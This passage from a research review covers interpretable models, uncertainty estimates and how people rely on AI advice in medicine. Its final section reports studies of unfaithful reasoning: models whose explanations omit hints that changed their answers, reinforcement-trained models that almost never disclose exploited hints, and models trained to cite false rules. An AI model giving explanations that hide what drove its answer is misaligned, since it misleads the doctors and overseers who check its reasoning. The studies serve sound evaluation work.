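On four datasets with 25 models each, reconciling the predictions cut the rate of disagreements larger than 5 points by 91 to 99.8 per cent. Accuracy ranged from 0.7 per cent lower than simple averaging to 2.6 per cent higher. Haghighat and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training one interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions, which would again give the hospital something short to read.

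Models can agree and still be wrong. In Haghighat and colleagues' method, part of each correction moves a model towards the others whether or not they are right, and the researchers acknowledge that the method does little about errors that all the models share. A hospital should therefore record how much the models disagreed before it reconciled them, because the method itself creates some of the later agreement.

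### Explanations that include their own uncertainty

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and add uncertainty estimates to its explanations. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Calibrated Explanations, which gives an interval for each prediction and for the weight of each input. In an invented example, a doctor might read that a patient's risk is 33 per cent (30 to 35), and that low blood oxygen adds 12 percentage points to it (5 to 16).

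The interval for the prediction comes from Venn-Abers calibration. The program adds the new patient to a set of past cases, first as if she had recovered and then as if she had deteriorated, and fits an isotonic regression each time. Suppose both fits group her with the same 19 past patients, of whom 6 deteriorated. The two estimates are 6/20 = 30 per cent and 7/20 = 35 per cent. A formula combines them into one figure:

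0.35 / (1 − 0.30 + 0.35) = 33 per cent

If the group had contained 199 past patients, 60 of whom deteriorated, the interval would have been 30 to 30.5 per cent. The doctor can therefore tell from a wide interval that few comparable cases support the figure.

Löfström and colleagues reason that the interval must contain the true probability, but this is true at most for the group as a whole, and its members may have very different risks. When the model is a black box, they have only their similar scores in common, so the doctor still can't tell which patients the figure describes.

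The intervals around the weights are useful in a similar way. If the interval for breathing rate runs from −3 to +6 points, the doctor knows not to rely much on that weight. But the method explains one fixed model, so its intervals don't cover the different weights that an equally accurate model might have. A doctor with an explanation of Scorecard 1 would still not learn that Scorecard 2 treats drug A as protective. The weights also have the usual limits of post-hoc explanations.

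Sokol and colleagues use uncertainty to choose the explanation. An ordinary search for a counterfactual (a similar case with a different prediction) can produce a combination of measurements that no real patient has, for which the model's prediction is unreliable. Their method trains 20 neural networks and changes the patient's measurements in small steps towards the wanted prediction, avoiding regions where the networks disagree. Once the wanted outcome is more likely than not, it also avoids regions where similar patients have different outcomes.

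Sokol and colleagues compared two versions of the method with four existing ones on nine datasets. The version that used only uncertainty was generally better at suggesting changes that led to the desired prediction and placed the person clearly among cases with that outcome, but its suggestions were less plausible and further from the person's actual situation. Adding a penalty for distance largely fixed these problems and made the method competitive with the existing ones, though it somewhat weakened the first two qualities. They also expect such counterfactuals to remain valid when someone retrains the model, which would help with predictive multiplicity, but they did not test this with any of their six measures.

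They go further and call interpretability and uncertainty "different views of the same underlying idea". They reason that any estimate of uncertainty depends on assumptions about the model, and a readable model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good argument for readable models, but their experiments don't test it, because the uncertainty estimates came from 20 networks that nobody can read.

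### One model to read, many to compare

A less ambitious arrangement may get most of the benefit. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest storing a small number of alternative models and reporting, for each person, the share that disagree with the majority. When that share is high, a human should be involved in the decision. A hospital could do this with scorecards. The doctor would read one scorecard as before, and next to the result she might see that 30 of 100 comparably accurate scorecards would have sent this patient home.

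The alternatives are scorecards too, so she could read one that disagrees and see why. If it gave no points for age, for example, she would learn that the records aren't enough to determine how much age matters for this patient. Training 100 small models takes little computing, and nobody has to read them all.

Comparing models can reveal uncertainty only where the models disagree. When Lockfisch and colleagues let groups of networks answer only if all members agreed, the answers generally became more accurate and more consistent, but the networks still agreed on some wrong diagnoses from chest X-rays. Comparing models would probably have missed the asthma pattern too, because most accurate models would have learned it.

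## How people use explanations and stated uncertainty

A hospital can give a doctor a scorecard she can read, or a black-box model that comes with explanations and probabilities. Either helps patients only if it improves her decisions. To test whether such tools improve decisions, researchers give people advice from a model that is sometimes wrong, vary the information shown with it, such as explanations or probabilities, and record when people follow the advice.

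Reliance is how far a person follows a model's advice. It is appropriate when she follows good advice and rejects bad. She can fail by accepting bad advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting good advice (under-reliance), and her results depend on both:

share of decisions correct = (share of advice that is right × share of right advice followed) + (share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice corrected)

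Suppose a model is right for 80 per cent of patients, and a doctor follows 90 per cent of its right advice and corrects 30 per cent of its wrong advice. She is right for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78 per cent of patients, slightly fewer than if she had always followed the model.

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) found in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* that rejecting good advice can do more harm than accepting bad advice. They asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees to look for bleeding in the brain on 50 head scans. Everyone saw each scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI's answer, and once with the answer plus annotations. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that the AI was right in 80 per cent of cases. That gave each person 40 chances to reject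 good advice and only 10 to accept bad advice. Rejecting a fifth of the good advice would cause 8 mistakes, compared with 5 from accepting half of the bad advice.

The annotations reduced under-reliance and improved diagnoses, particularly in difficult cases with bleeding. They did not save time. Doctors still had to look at the scan, but they could compare the annotation with what they saw.

### Following a model and catching its mistakes

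In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at spotting its large errors, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them. This result counts against the argument that people who can follow a model will notice when it goes wrong.

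In the pneumonia project, by contrast, researchers found the asthma pattern because they could read a model's rules. But they were specialists studying the whole model before anyone used it, and they had colleagues who knew that asthma was dangerous. A doctor who sees one patient at a time on a busy ward is more like the people estimating apartment prices. The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that readable models protect patients in everyday use, but much less reason to doubt the value of inspecting a model beforehand.

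People may not even understand readable models better than black boxes. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this with two readable models and two black boxes in each of two settings. One set of models predicted which Portuguese school students were likely to fail, and the other estimated house values in King County, Washington. Participants had to anticipate a model's output for a particular student or house and name the model's most important input. Scores did not differ significantly between readable models and black boxes on either task, and people working with black boxes had the highest average scores.

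Part of the reason is that people misread the interpretable models. When they were shown a diagram of a decision tree, they often named the input in its first question as the most important, whether or not it was. More information helped only when it did not confuse them. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works.

That conclusion is fair for the two tasks they set. But someone could perfectly predict a pneumonia model's output, including the low risk it gives asthmatic patients, without realising that the low risk is a mistake. Noticing the mistake would require comparing the output with prior knowledge of asthma, which neither task involved.

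### Explanations that persuade

Written explanations can also make people more likely to accept advice without making them better judges of it. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. This helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong, so the net effect depends largely on how often the AI is right.

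Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's explanation from that of its answer by showing people the answer first and the explanation second. In each puzzle, 27 master's students chose which of eight options completed a pattern of shapes. The explanation was either written or a heat map of the parts of the picture that mattered most. Seeing the answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent, but adding the explanation did not raise it further (48.8 per cent). Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

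In a second experiment, 100 students solved ten puzzles each, in five groups of 20. One group worked alone and was right 24.6 per cent of the time. The others saw an AI's answers, six right and four wrong, some with additional information. A third experiment used verbal reasoning questions of the kind set in the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with four groups of 20 and again six right answers and four wrong. The table compares the groups for which the contrast was clearest:

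| Information shown with the AI's answer | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shape puzzles** | | | |
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| **Verbal reasoning** | | | |
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Written explanation by an AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Written explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
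| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the shape puzzles, people seem to have caught more than twice as many mistakes when shown probabilities as when shown a fluent explanation (30 out of 80 answers against 13 out of 80). But the differences in correction rates across the four groups with AI help were not statistically significant (p = .055). If the type of information made no difference, results at least this uneven would occur about one time in 18.

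The two groups also had help from different AIs, so they may have seen different mistakes, some easier to catch than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, wrote the explanations, and DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles, produced the probabilities. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between any two of the four groups with AI help.

The pattern reversed on the verbal questions, where the overall differences were significant. Written explanations by ChatGPT-5 helped people follow more of the good advice and correct more of the bad. People who received these explanations were the only group in either experiment to do significantly better than the others with AI help, and they scored well above the AI's own 60 per cent.

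Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the explanation matters because people can easily compare a verbal argument with a verbal question, but have to translate a verbal account of a shape puzzle back into shapes. The probabilities also differed in quality. On the verbal questions, the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the probabilities did little to help people spot its errors.

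They accept that their experiments can't separate these causes, because the task, the AI, the explanations and the probabilities all changed at once. The expert explanations were also in words, but people did much better with the AI's explanations, so a matching format cannot be enough.

### The same explanation for patients and doctors

Students solving puzzles have little in common with doctors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both lay people and doctors on photographs of skin. The 623 lay participants had to tell melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from harmless moles. Each saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Its help raised their accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent on average, but the size of the benefit, and of the harm when the AI was wrong, depended on what else they saw:

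| Information shown | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and the AI's confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations shifted people's answers most towards the AI's, whether the AI was right or wrong. People trusted these explanations even when dermatologists rated them as poor. When the AI was wrong, its explanation often cited standard signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border, that were only partly present or hard to see, so people without training could not easily dispute it.

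Even so, written explanations gave the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for showing the answer with the AI's confidence. The AI gave 10 right answers out of 12, so the larger gains from deferring to it when it was right outweighed the larger losses when it was wrong. If the effects in the table stayed the same for a less accurate AI, written explanations would remain the better choice as long as the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time.

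Accuracy is a poor measure here, however, because missing a melanoma is far worse than having a harmless mole examined. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Their first choice was right only 11.5 per cent of the time without help, and the AI raised this by 21.5 points. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy. Written explanations helped least, with a gain of 17.7 points, but the difference between giving these and showing the AI's answer with its confidence could easily have been chance.

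In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu tells Zewe that a clinician starts with a diagnosis and compares the AI's reasoning with her training, so "a bad explanation gets caught". Someone without training, Xu says, uses the same explanation to form an opinion.

It is plausible that expertise protects people from wrong advice, but the doctors may have resisted such advice less than their accuracy suggests. Their accuracy started at 11.5 per cent, so it couldn't fall by more than 11.5 percentage points. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have deferred completely without becoming less accurate. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. More of the students than of the doctors were right only when the AI was right, which fits the idea that expertise protects people.

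People may also benefit from deciding before they see the advice. Among doctors who saw written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. That is a difference of about four people, with about 19 doctors in each group. Final accuracy did not depend on the order, so the case for having doctors commit to a diagnosis first is reasonable but not well established.

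Specialists can benefit from a model's written reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases, each with a short description and a scan. Some worked alone, and the others had help from GPT-4 in one of three forms. A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points, while one with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points, which could have been chance.

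Some of that gain came from better advice rather than from the explanation. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning still did better after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference. But the reasoning had no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which all forms of help were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this second test excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. It also leaves few cases to compare. The trial therefore supports giving radiologists step-by-step reasoning, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from reading it.

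### Showing how unsure the model is

A probability is shorter than an explanation and contains less that could persuade people, but it is useful only if it is reliable and people understand it.

In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge whether an AI had correctly answered a question about a photograph. Participants read the question, the answer and the AI's explanation but could not see the photograph, much like a blind person using such a system. In one example, the AI answered that a picture showed noon, citing the shadows and a clock on a building, but the right answer was afternoon.

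The researchers added two scores to such explanations. For the first, an AI turned the explanation's claims into yes-or-no questions and then answered them from the photograph. The score was the share of claims it confirmed. The second measured how strongly the explanation supported the chosen answer over the alternatives. The explanation for "noon" scored 0.50 and 0.57, which multiply to about 0.29. On one set of questions, showing people this product raised their accuracy by 11.1 points and cut over-reliance by 15.4 points, compared with the explanation alone. (These figures leave out the answers people marked as "unsure".)

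He and colleagues then kept the wording the same and changed only which score people saw. The scores' calibration errors accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy, though this figure is rough because the comparison covered only four kinds of score. It makes sense that people were less accurate when scores were poorly calibrated, because these participants couldn't make up for a misleading number by looking at the picture. The name the researchers gave the score made little difference.

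This seems to conflict with the finding of Perez-Lebel and colleagues that calibration error is a poor guide to how much recalibrating a model would help. But they studied decisions at one fixed threshold, where most errors in a probability are harmless. Errors anywhere on the scale may mislead people who decide for themselves what counts as a high score.

It is less obvious what the uncertainty should refer to when a language model gives a long answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, along with a language model's answers, half of which were right. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw one uncertainty figure for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the argument with an uncertainty figure for each step, and a fourth saw individual words shaded red according to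 how unsure the model was of them. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

More detailed displays of uncertainty did not make people more careful. People who saw uncertainty marked by shaded words agreed with the model 73.0 per cent of the time, against 67.4 per cent for those shown no uncertainty. People who saw the uncertainty diagram were less likely to click on links or search the web than those shown no uncertainty, perhaps because they treated the diagram as a check. Accuracy was between 61.7 and 65.7 per cent in all four groups, with no significant differences. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the model's uncertainty estimates were overconfident, in which case no way of displaying them would have helped much.

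Professionals can also misread uncertainty about things they deal with every day. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool with 16 staff at a German hospital, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed each forecast as a line, and another added a shaded band that widened as the forecast became less certain.

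Staff who saw the bands identified the days that needed action almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.94 out of 1. They did much worse at identifying the days when the forecast of care was most certain (0.38) and the days when the forecast of absences was least certain (0.31), even though a note explaining the bands was available. The bands also lowered people's confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a scale of 1 to 7.

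If the forecasts were unreliable, staff should have been less confident in plans based on them. This experiment can't show whether their new level of confidence was right, because the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions. The wrong answers are a greater concern than the lower confidence, since someone who misreads a band may plan for the wrong days.

The same staff also reviewed six suggested changes to a schedule, such as giving a nurse a day off, with and without a short reason. They accepted 4.50 suggestions on average with reasons and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they spent 65 per cent of their time looking at the schedule itself when given reasons, compared with 73 per cent without them. Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons reduced the need to check the schedule, but staff may also have checked less than they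 should have. The study can't show which, because it counted how many suggestions people accepted, not how many they were right to accept.

### Giving people a list of possible answers

A longer prediction set indicates more uncertainty. If a model lists one possible diagnosis for one patient and five for another, the doctor knows that it has ruled out more for the first. The coverage guarantee applies only to how often the set contains the true diagnosis, so the doctor can still choose a wrong diagnosis from a set that includes the right one.

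*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell and colleagues, 2024) reports randomised experiments in which people were more accurate with conformal sets, which vary in length from case to case, than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared conformal sets with single best answers and fixed-length lists as aids for labelling photographs. For easy photographs, the sets were no better than the alternatives and sometimes worse. They had some advantage for photographs unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were short.

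These results fit together if the benefit depends on what people do with the list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users for the task of identifying species. An expert verifier always recognises the right answer if it is on the list, and a random guesser picks from the list blindly. Suppose one method's sets contain the right species 95 per cent of the time and always list five, while another's contain it 80 per cent of the time and always list two:

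| | Five species, 95% coverage | Two species, 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Expert verifier | 95% correct | 80% correct |
| Random guesser | 19% correct | 40% correct |

An expert should have the longer list and a novice the shorter one, so no single level of coverage suits both. Real people fall somewhere between the two.

In a trial by Spitzer and colleagues, one group of radiologists saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, in order and with a short justification for each. The right diagnosis was on the list in 80 per cent of cases and at the top in 65 per cent. These radiologists were only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, a difference that could have been due to chance. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they chose it 63 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on whether its justification was sound. Radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis with little explanation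 chose it 25 to 31 per cent of the time.

A conformal set is usually longer for harder cases, but the radiologists' ranked list had a fixed length, so they could not use its length to identify those cases. They could also see which diagnosis the AI ranked first. The percentages for wrong advice come from only seven cases for the list and five for the single diagnosis, so the difference may partly reflect which cases they were. Still, the trial shows that experts do not always pick the right answer from a list that contains it.

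Hullman and colleagues also warn that people may take the coverage as a guarantee about an individual case. Researchers have made this mistake in print, describing conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. A doctor who makes the same mistake could be too confident about the kind of patient for whom the sets perform badly.

### What the helpful cases have in common

Explanations tended to help when people could check them. A radiologist can compare step-by-step reasoning with the scan, and a student can compare an argument with the wording of a question. Lay people looking at a mole could read an explanation that mentioned an irregular border, but they couldn't judge whether the border was irregular enough to matter.

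Checking a model's answer must also be easier than redoing the task. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task, but not when they were equally complex. Paying people for right answers also reduced over-reliance, which suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain.

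Some people check explanations without prompting. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants found an AI's mistakes by comparing its explanation with the evidence. They also reported using explanations slightly more often when the AI was right (55.5 per cent) than when it was wrong (48.1 per cent). The researchers expected explanations of the AI's uncertainty to work better than the other explanations, but they did not.

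It also matters whether the person can contribute something the model lacks, either a fact that isn't in the records, such as how ill a patient looks or the danger of asthma, or an independent attempt at the problem. The students who read ChatGPT-5's arguments had no more information than it did, but they were right 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ChatGPT-5, so some of them must have reasoned better than it did on the questions it got wrong. Someone who can contribute neither will usually do best to follow an accurate model, and an explanation can help them only by making them more willing to do so.

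People can use a model's probabilities to decide which answers to check, provided that the model gives lower probabilities to its wrong answers. The probabilities don't explain why an answer is wrong. Cohen and colleagues calculated the share of shape puzzles that would have been answered correctly if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise used the student's answer. The share would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent. The program would have gained about 11.5 percentage points by accepting right answers that the students had rejected, and lost about 2.5 by accepting wrong answers that they had corrected. These figures are estimates from answers already collected, not results from a test on new people.

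These two conditions don't explain why students did better with an AI's arguments than with an expert's, or why radiologists followed so many wrong diagnoses at the top of a list even though they had the scan and the training to check it. The pattern is a reasonable guide to where explanations might help, but few of the experiments varied one condition at a time, so a hospital would still need to test explanations with its own staff.

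### How many mistakes would staff have to catch?

Most of these experiments count how often people gave the right answer. Hullman and colleagues object that this is a poor measure of how good a decision was. A doctor who sends a patient for tests because a photograph suggests melanoma has made a good decision, even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis, which is harmless by comparison. A hospital choosing between two models should therefore compare their expected losses, taking into account how staff will use each one.

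Here is such a comparison for 1,000 pneumonia patients, with invented numbers. As before, a miss costs 4 units and a false alarm costs 1. The black box is more accurate, but staff can read the scorecard and may therefore catch more of its mistakes. Alternatively, the black box can pass 50 uncertain cases to a senior doctor, at 0.5 units each:

| | Misses | False alarms | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
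|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 20 | 90 | 0 | 170 |
| Scorecard | 25 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Scorecard, staff catch 8 more misses | 17 | 100 | 0 | 168 |
| Black box, defers 50 cases | 12 | 80 | 25 | 153 |

Without help from staff, the scorecard costs 30 units more. Each miss that staff catch saves 4 units, so the scorecard becomes the better choice once they catch 8 of its 25 misses (30 / 4 = 7.5, rounded up), or about a third.

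The 8 catches have to be additional to what staff would achieve with the black box, so the experiments in which students corrected between 16 and 48 per cent of wrong advice don't show that a third is achievable. If staff catch 20 per cent of the misses with either model, the black box costs 170 − 16 = 154 and the scorecard costs 200 − 20 = 180. Even if they caught every miss, the black box would cost 90 and the scorecard 100. With these numbers, the scorecard is never cheaper when the catch rate is the same for both models.

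The scorecard is the better choice only if its readability helps staff catch a much larger share of misses. If they catch 20 per cent of the black box's misses, they must catch 12 of the scorecard's 25, or 48 per cent, which is an increase of 28 percentage points. In the experiment with verbal questions, the best explanations raised the correction rate by 20 points, from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent.

Staff will also sometimes overrule the scorecard when it is right. Each patient they admit needlessly adds 1 unit. If they catch 8 misses but also admit 5 patients who would have recovered at home, the scorecard costs 173 and the black box is better again. In general, compared with a black box whose advice everyone follows, the scorecard is worth choosing only if

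4 × misses caught − needless admissions added > 30

Deferral does better in this example because the senior doctor reviews the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. The 50 reviews add 25 units to the total, and avoiding 8 misses and 10 false alarms removes 42, so the total falls from 170 to 153. Staff using the scorecard would have to catch 12 misses to do as well, assuming they made no new mistakes.

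The benefit of deferral depends just as much on people. If the senior doctor avoided only 4 misses and 5 false alarms, she would save 21 units but add 25, and the hospital would do better to use the black box without deferral. The scorecard could also defer uncertain cases, and if deferral saved the same 17 units with both models, the gap between them would still be 30 units.

A hospital can estimate most of these numbers by having staff judge past cases with each model. It should record every time staff don't follow the model's advice, including when the advice was right. It should also include some cases like the asthmatic patients, where the records are misleading, because a readable model is supposed to help people catch the mistakes that such records cause. Someone other than the model's builders would have to decide the right answers for those cases, since the recorded outcomes would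 make the model look correct.

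## Language models: stated reasons and stated confidence

A doctor who asks a language model whether to send a pneumonia patient home can get an answer, a page of reasons and a confidence figure. The model generates all of this one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from probabilities that a neural network calculates from the text so far. The reasons and the confidence figure are therefore outputs, like the answer. Reading the reasons doesn't show how the model calculated its answer, whereas a scorecard's points are the calculation itself.

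Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The network uses this text to calculate the answer, so it is more than a post-hoc explanation. But the answer can also depend on things in the question that the reasoning never mentions.

Accuracy is also less clear-cut, because someone has to decide which wordings count as correct. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, graded the same answers from five small models by two rules. One rule required an exact match with the reference answer. The other also accepted answers that contained the reference answer or formed part of it. Accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower under the exact-match rule.

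### Do the reasons name what drove the answer?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers cannot observe this directly in a large network, so they often introduce a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer from the user. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it.

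Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7 per cent of the time for the worst model, Seed-1.6-Flash, and 89.9 per cent for the best, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose design Young followed, had found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. They also studied models that had learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Those models' reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

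These rates are rough, because deciding whether a passage acknowledges a hint takes judgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

A doctor who reads only a model's final answer may miss an influence that is mentioned in its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model. The hint appeared in the reasoning 88 per cent of the time and in the final answer only 33 per cent. These figures probably overstate how often the model disclosed the hint's influence, because they rely on keywords, and reasoning can mention a hint without stating that it decided the answer.

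Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that such tests work only on models that fall for hints, which newer models do less often. They propose a different standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one of their tests, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Five other language models then predict its answer for a second patient from the same dataset, who differs in at most two features. They do this once without the explanation and once with it:

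gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the improvement in the predictors' accuracy divided by their error rate without the explanation. If they are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent over 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics. The average gain was 43 per cent on one set of diabetes records and 6 per cent on moral dilemmas. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test that included human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

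Between 6 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2's answer was to drive straight on, and its explanation was based on a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, its answer changed to swerving.

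A further comparison by Mayne and colleagues weakens the positive case. They replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer, and the substitutes were only slightly less useful. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for Gemma 3. The difference was consistent across all five families tested, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some special access to their own workings. But a model without such access still provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit. Most of what the predictors learned from the explanations seems to have been how a language model would plausibly reason about the case, rather than how the model being explained did.

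### Planting the rule

Researchers can test an explanation more directly when they already know the model's true rule. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, built 720 such models. For each one, they generated a random decision tree that used up to four of ten facts about a case to make a decision, such as whether to buy a car. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter language model on 100,000 examples until it followed the tree at least 95 per cent of the time. A third of the models also learned to explain their answers by the true rule. Another third learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different facts, and the rest had no training in explanation.

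An investigator, itself a pair of language models, then saw ten cases with the model's answers and tried to work out the rule. Its score was the share of the model's answers to 90 other cases that it predicted correctly. Sometimes it also got the model's explanations, or the output of a method that looks inside the network:

| Information besides the ten answers | True explanations | No training in explanation | False explanations |
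|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

True explanations were the most useful information, and false ones were worse than no information. Gradients (how fast the answer changes with each input) helped a little in every column, and relevance patching, a related method, helped more. Sparse autoencoders, which break the network's activity into separate features, and circuit tracing, which follows how such features affect one another, are more ambitious but did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient methods gave high scores to facts that mattered for the decision, whereas the scores from most other methods depended mainly on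 which fact was being scored, whether or not the model used it.

In practice, an investigator wouldn't know which column applied. Compared with relevance patching, relying on the explanations gains 2.4 points if they are true and loses 5.6 if they are false. If those were the only two possibilities, the explanations would be the better choice only if their chance of being true exceeded 5.6 / (2.4 + 5.6), or 70 per cent. Several of the models in the hint tests fell short of that figure, although the two experiments measure different things. However, relevance patching requires access to the network's parameters, which a hospital that rents a commercial model doesn't usually have.

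Even the best method, relevance patching, left much of the behaviour unexplained. Its accuracy for untrained explanations and rules that used four facts was 60.8 per cent, not far above guessing. Ten random cases are very few, and an investigator who could choose the cases would probably do better. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods which fail on small models with simple rules are unlikely to succeed on harder problems. This is reasonable, but large models differ in kind as well as size, and nobody has shown that they store what they learn the way these models store a planted rule. The experiment also doesn't show how often ordinary models explain themselves truthfully, because the researchers' training determined how often these models did.

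### Three ways to measure confidence

There are three common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. One is to use the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answer, for example by taking their geometric mean. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60 per cent. Another is to prompt the model for a number expressing its confidence. The third is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree, so that seven matching answers out of ten count as 70 per cent.

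Token probabilities depend on wording, so a model that is sure of a fact but could phrase it in several ways may give each phrasing a low probability. They are also harder to use when the response includes long reasoning. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that many unimportant tokens would distort a score for the whole response, so researchers may score only the final answer. But the reasoning may already have settled on that answer, and the tokens that repeat it could have probabilities near 1 even if the reasoning is wrong. Checking whether repeated answers agree takes several times as much computation, and a model can make the same mistake every time.

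Comparisons between these methods often conflict, and Kim and Kang found one reason. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read the token probabilities. These are averages over five models and four sets of questions:

| Measure of confidence | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 43 points | 0.70 |
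| Token probabilities after the bare question | 31 points | 0.57 |
| Token probabilities after the original prompt | 31 points | 0.76 |

The AUC here is the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. Stated confidence had a higher AUC than token probabilities measured after the bare question, but a lower one than those measured after the original prompt, which had asked for an answer and a probability. The token probabilities had the same calibration error after both prompts, but they were usually too low after the bare question, averaging 15 per cent, and always too high after the original prompt, averaging 73 per cent. A hospital should therefore set its threshold using exactly the prompt it will use with patients.

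When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and asked how likely it was to be right, the models' stated confidence was only 5.6 points higher for right answers than for plausible wrong ones. These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so their error of 43 points is weak evidence about the best current models. But the effect of the prompt also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

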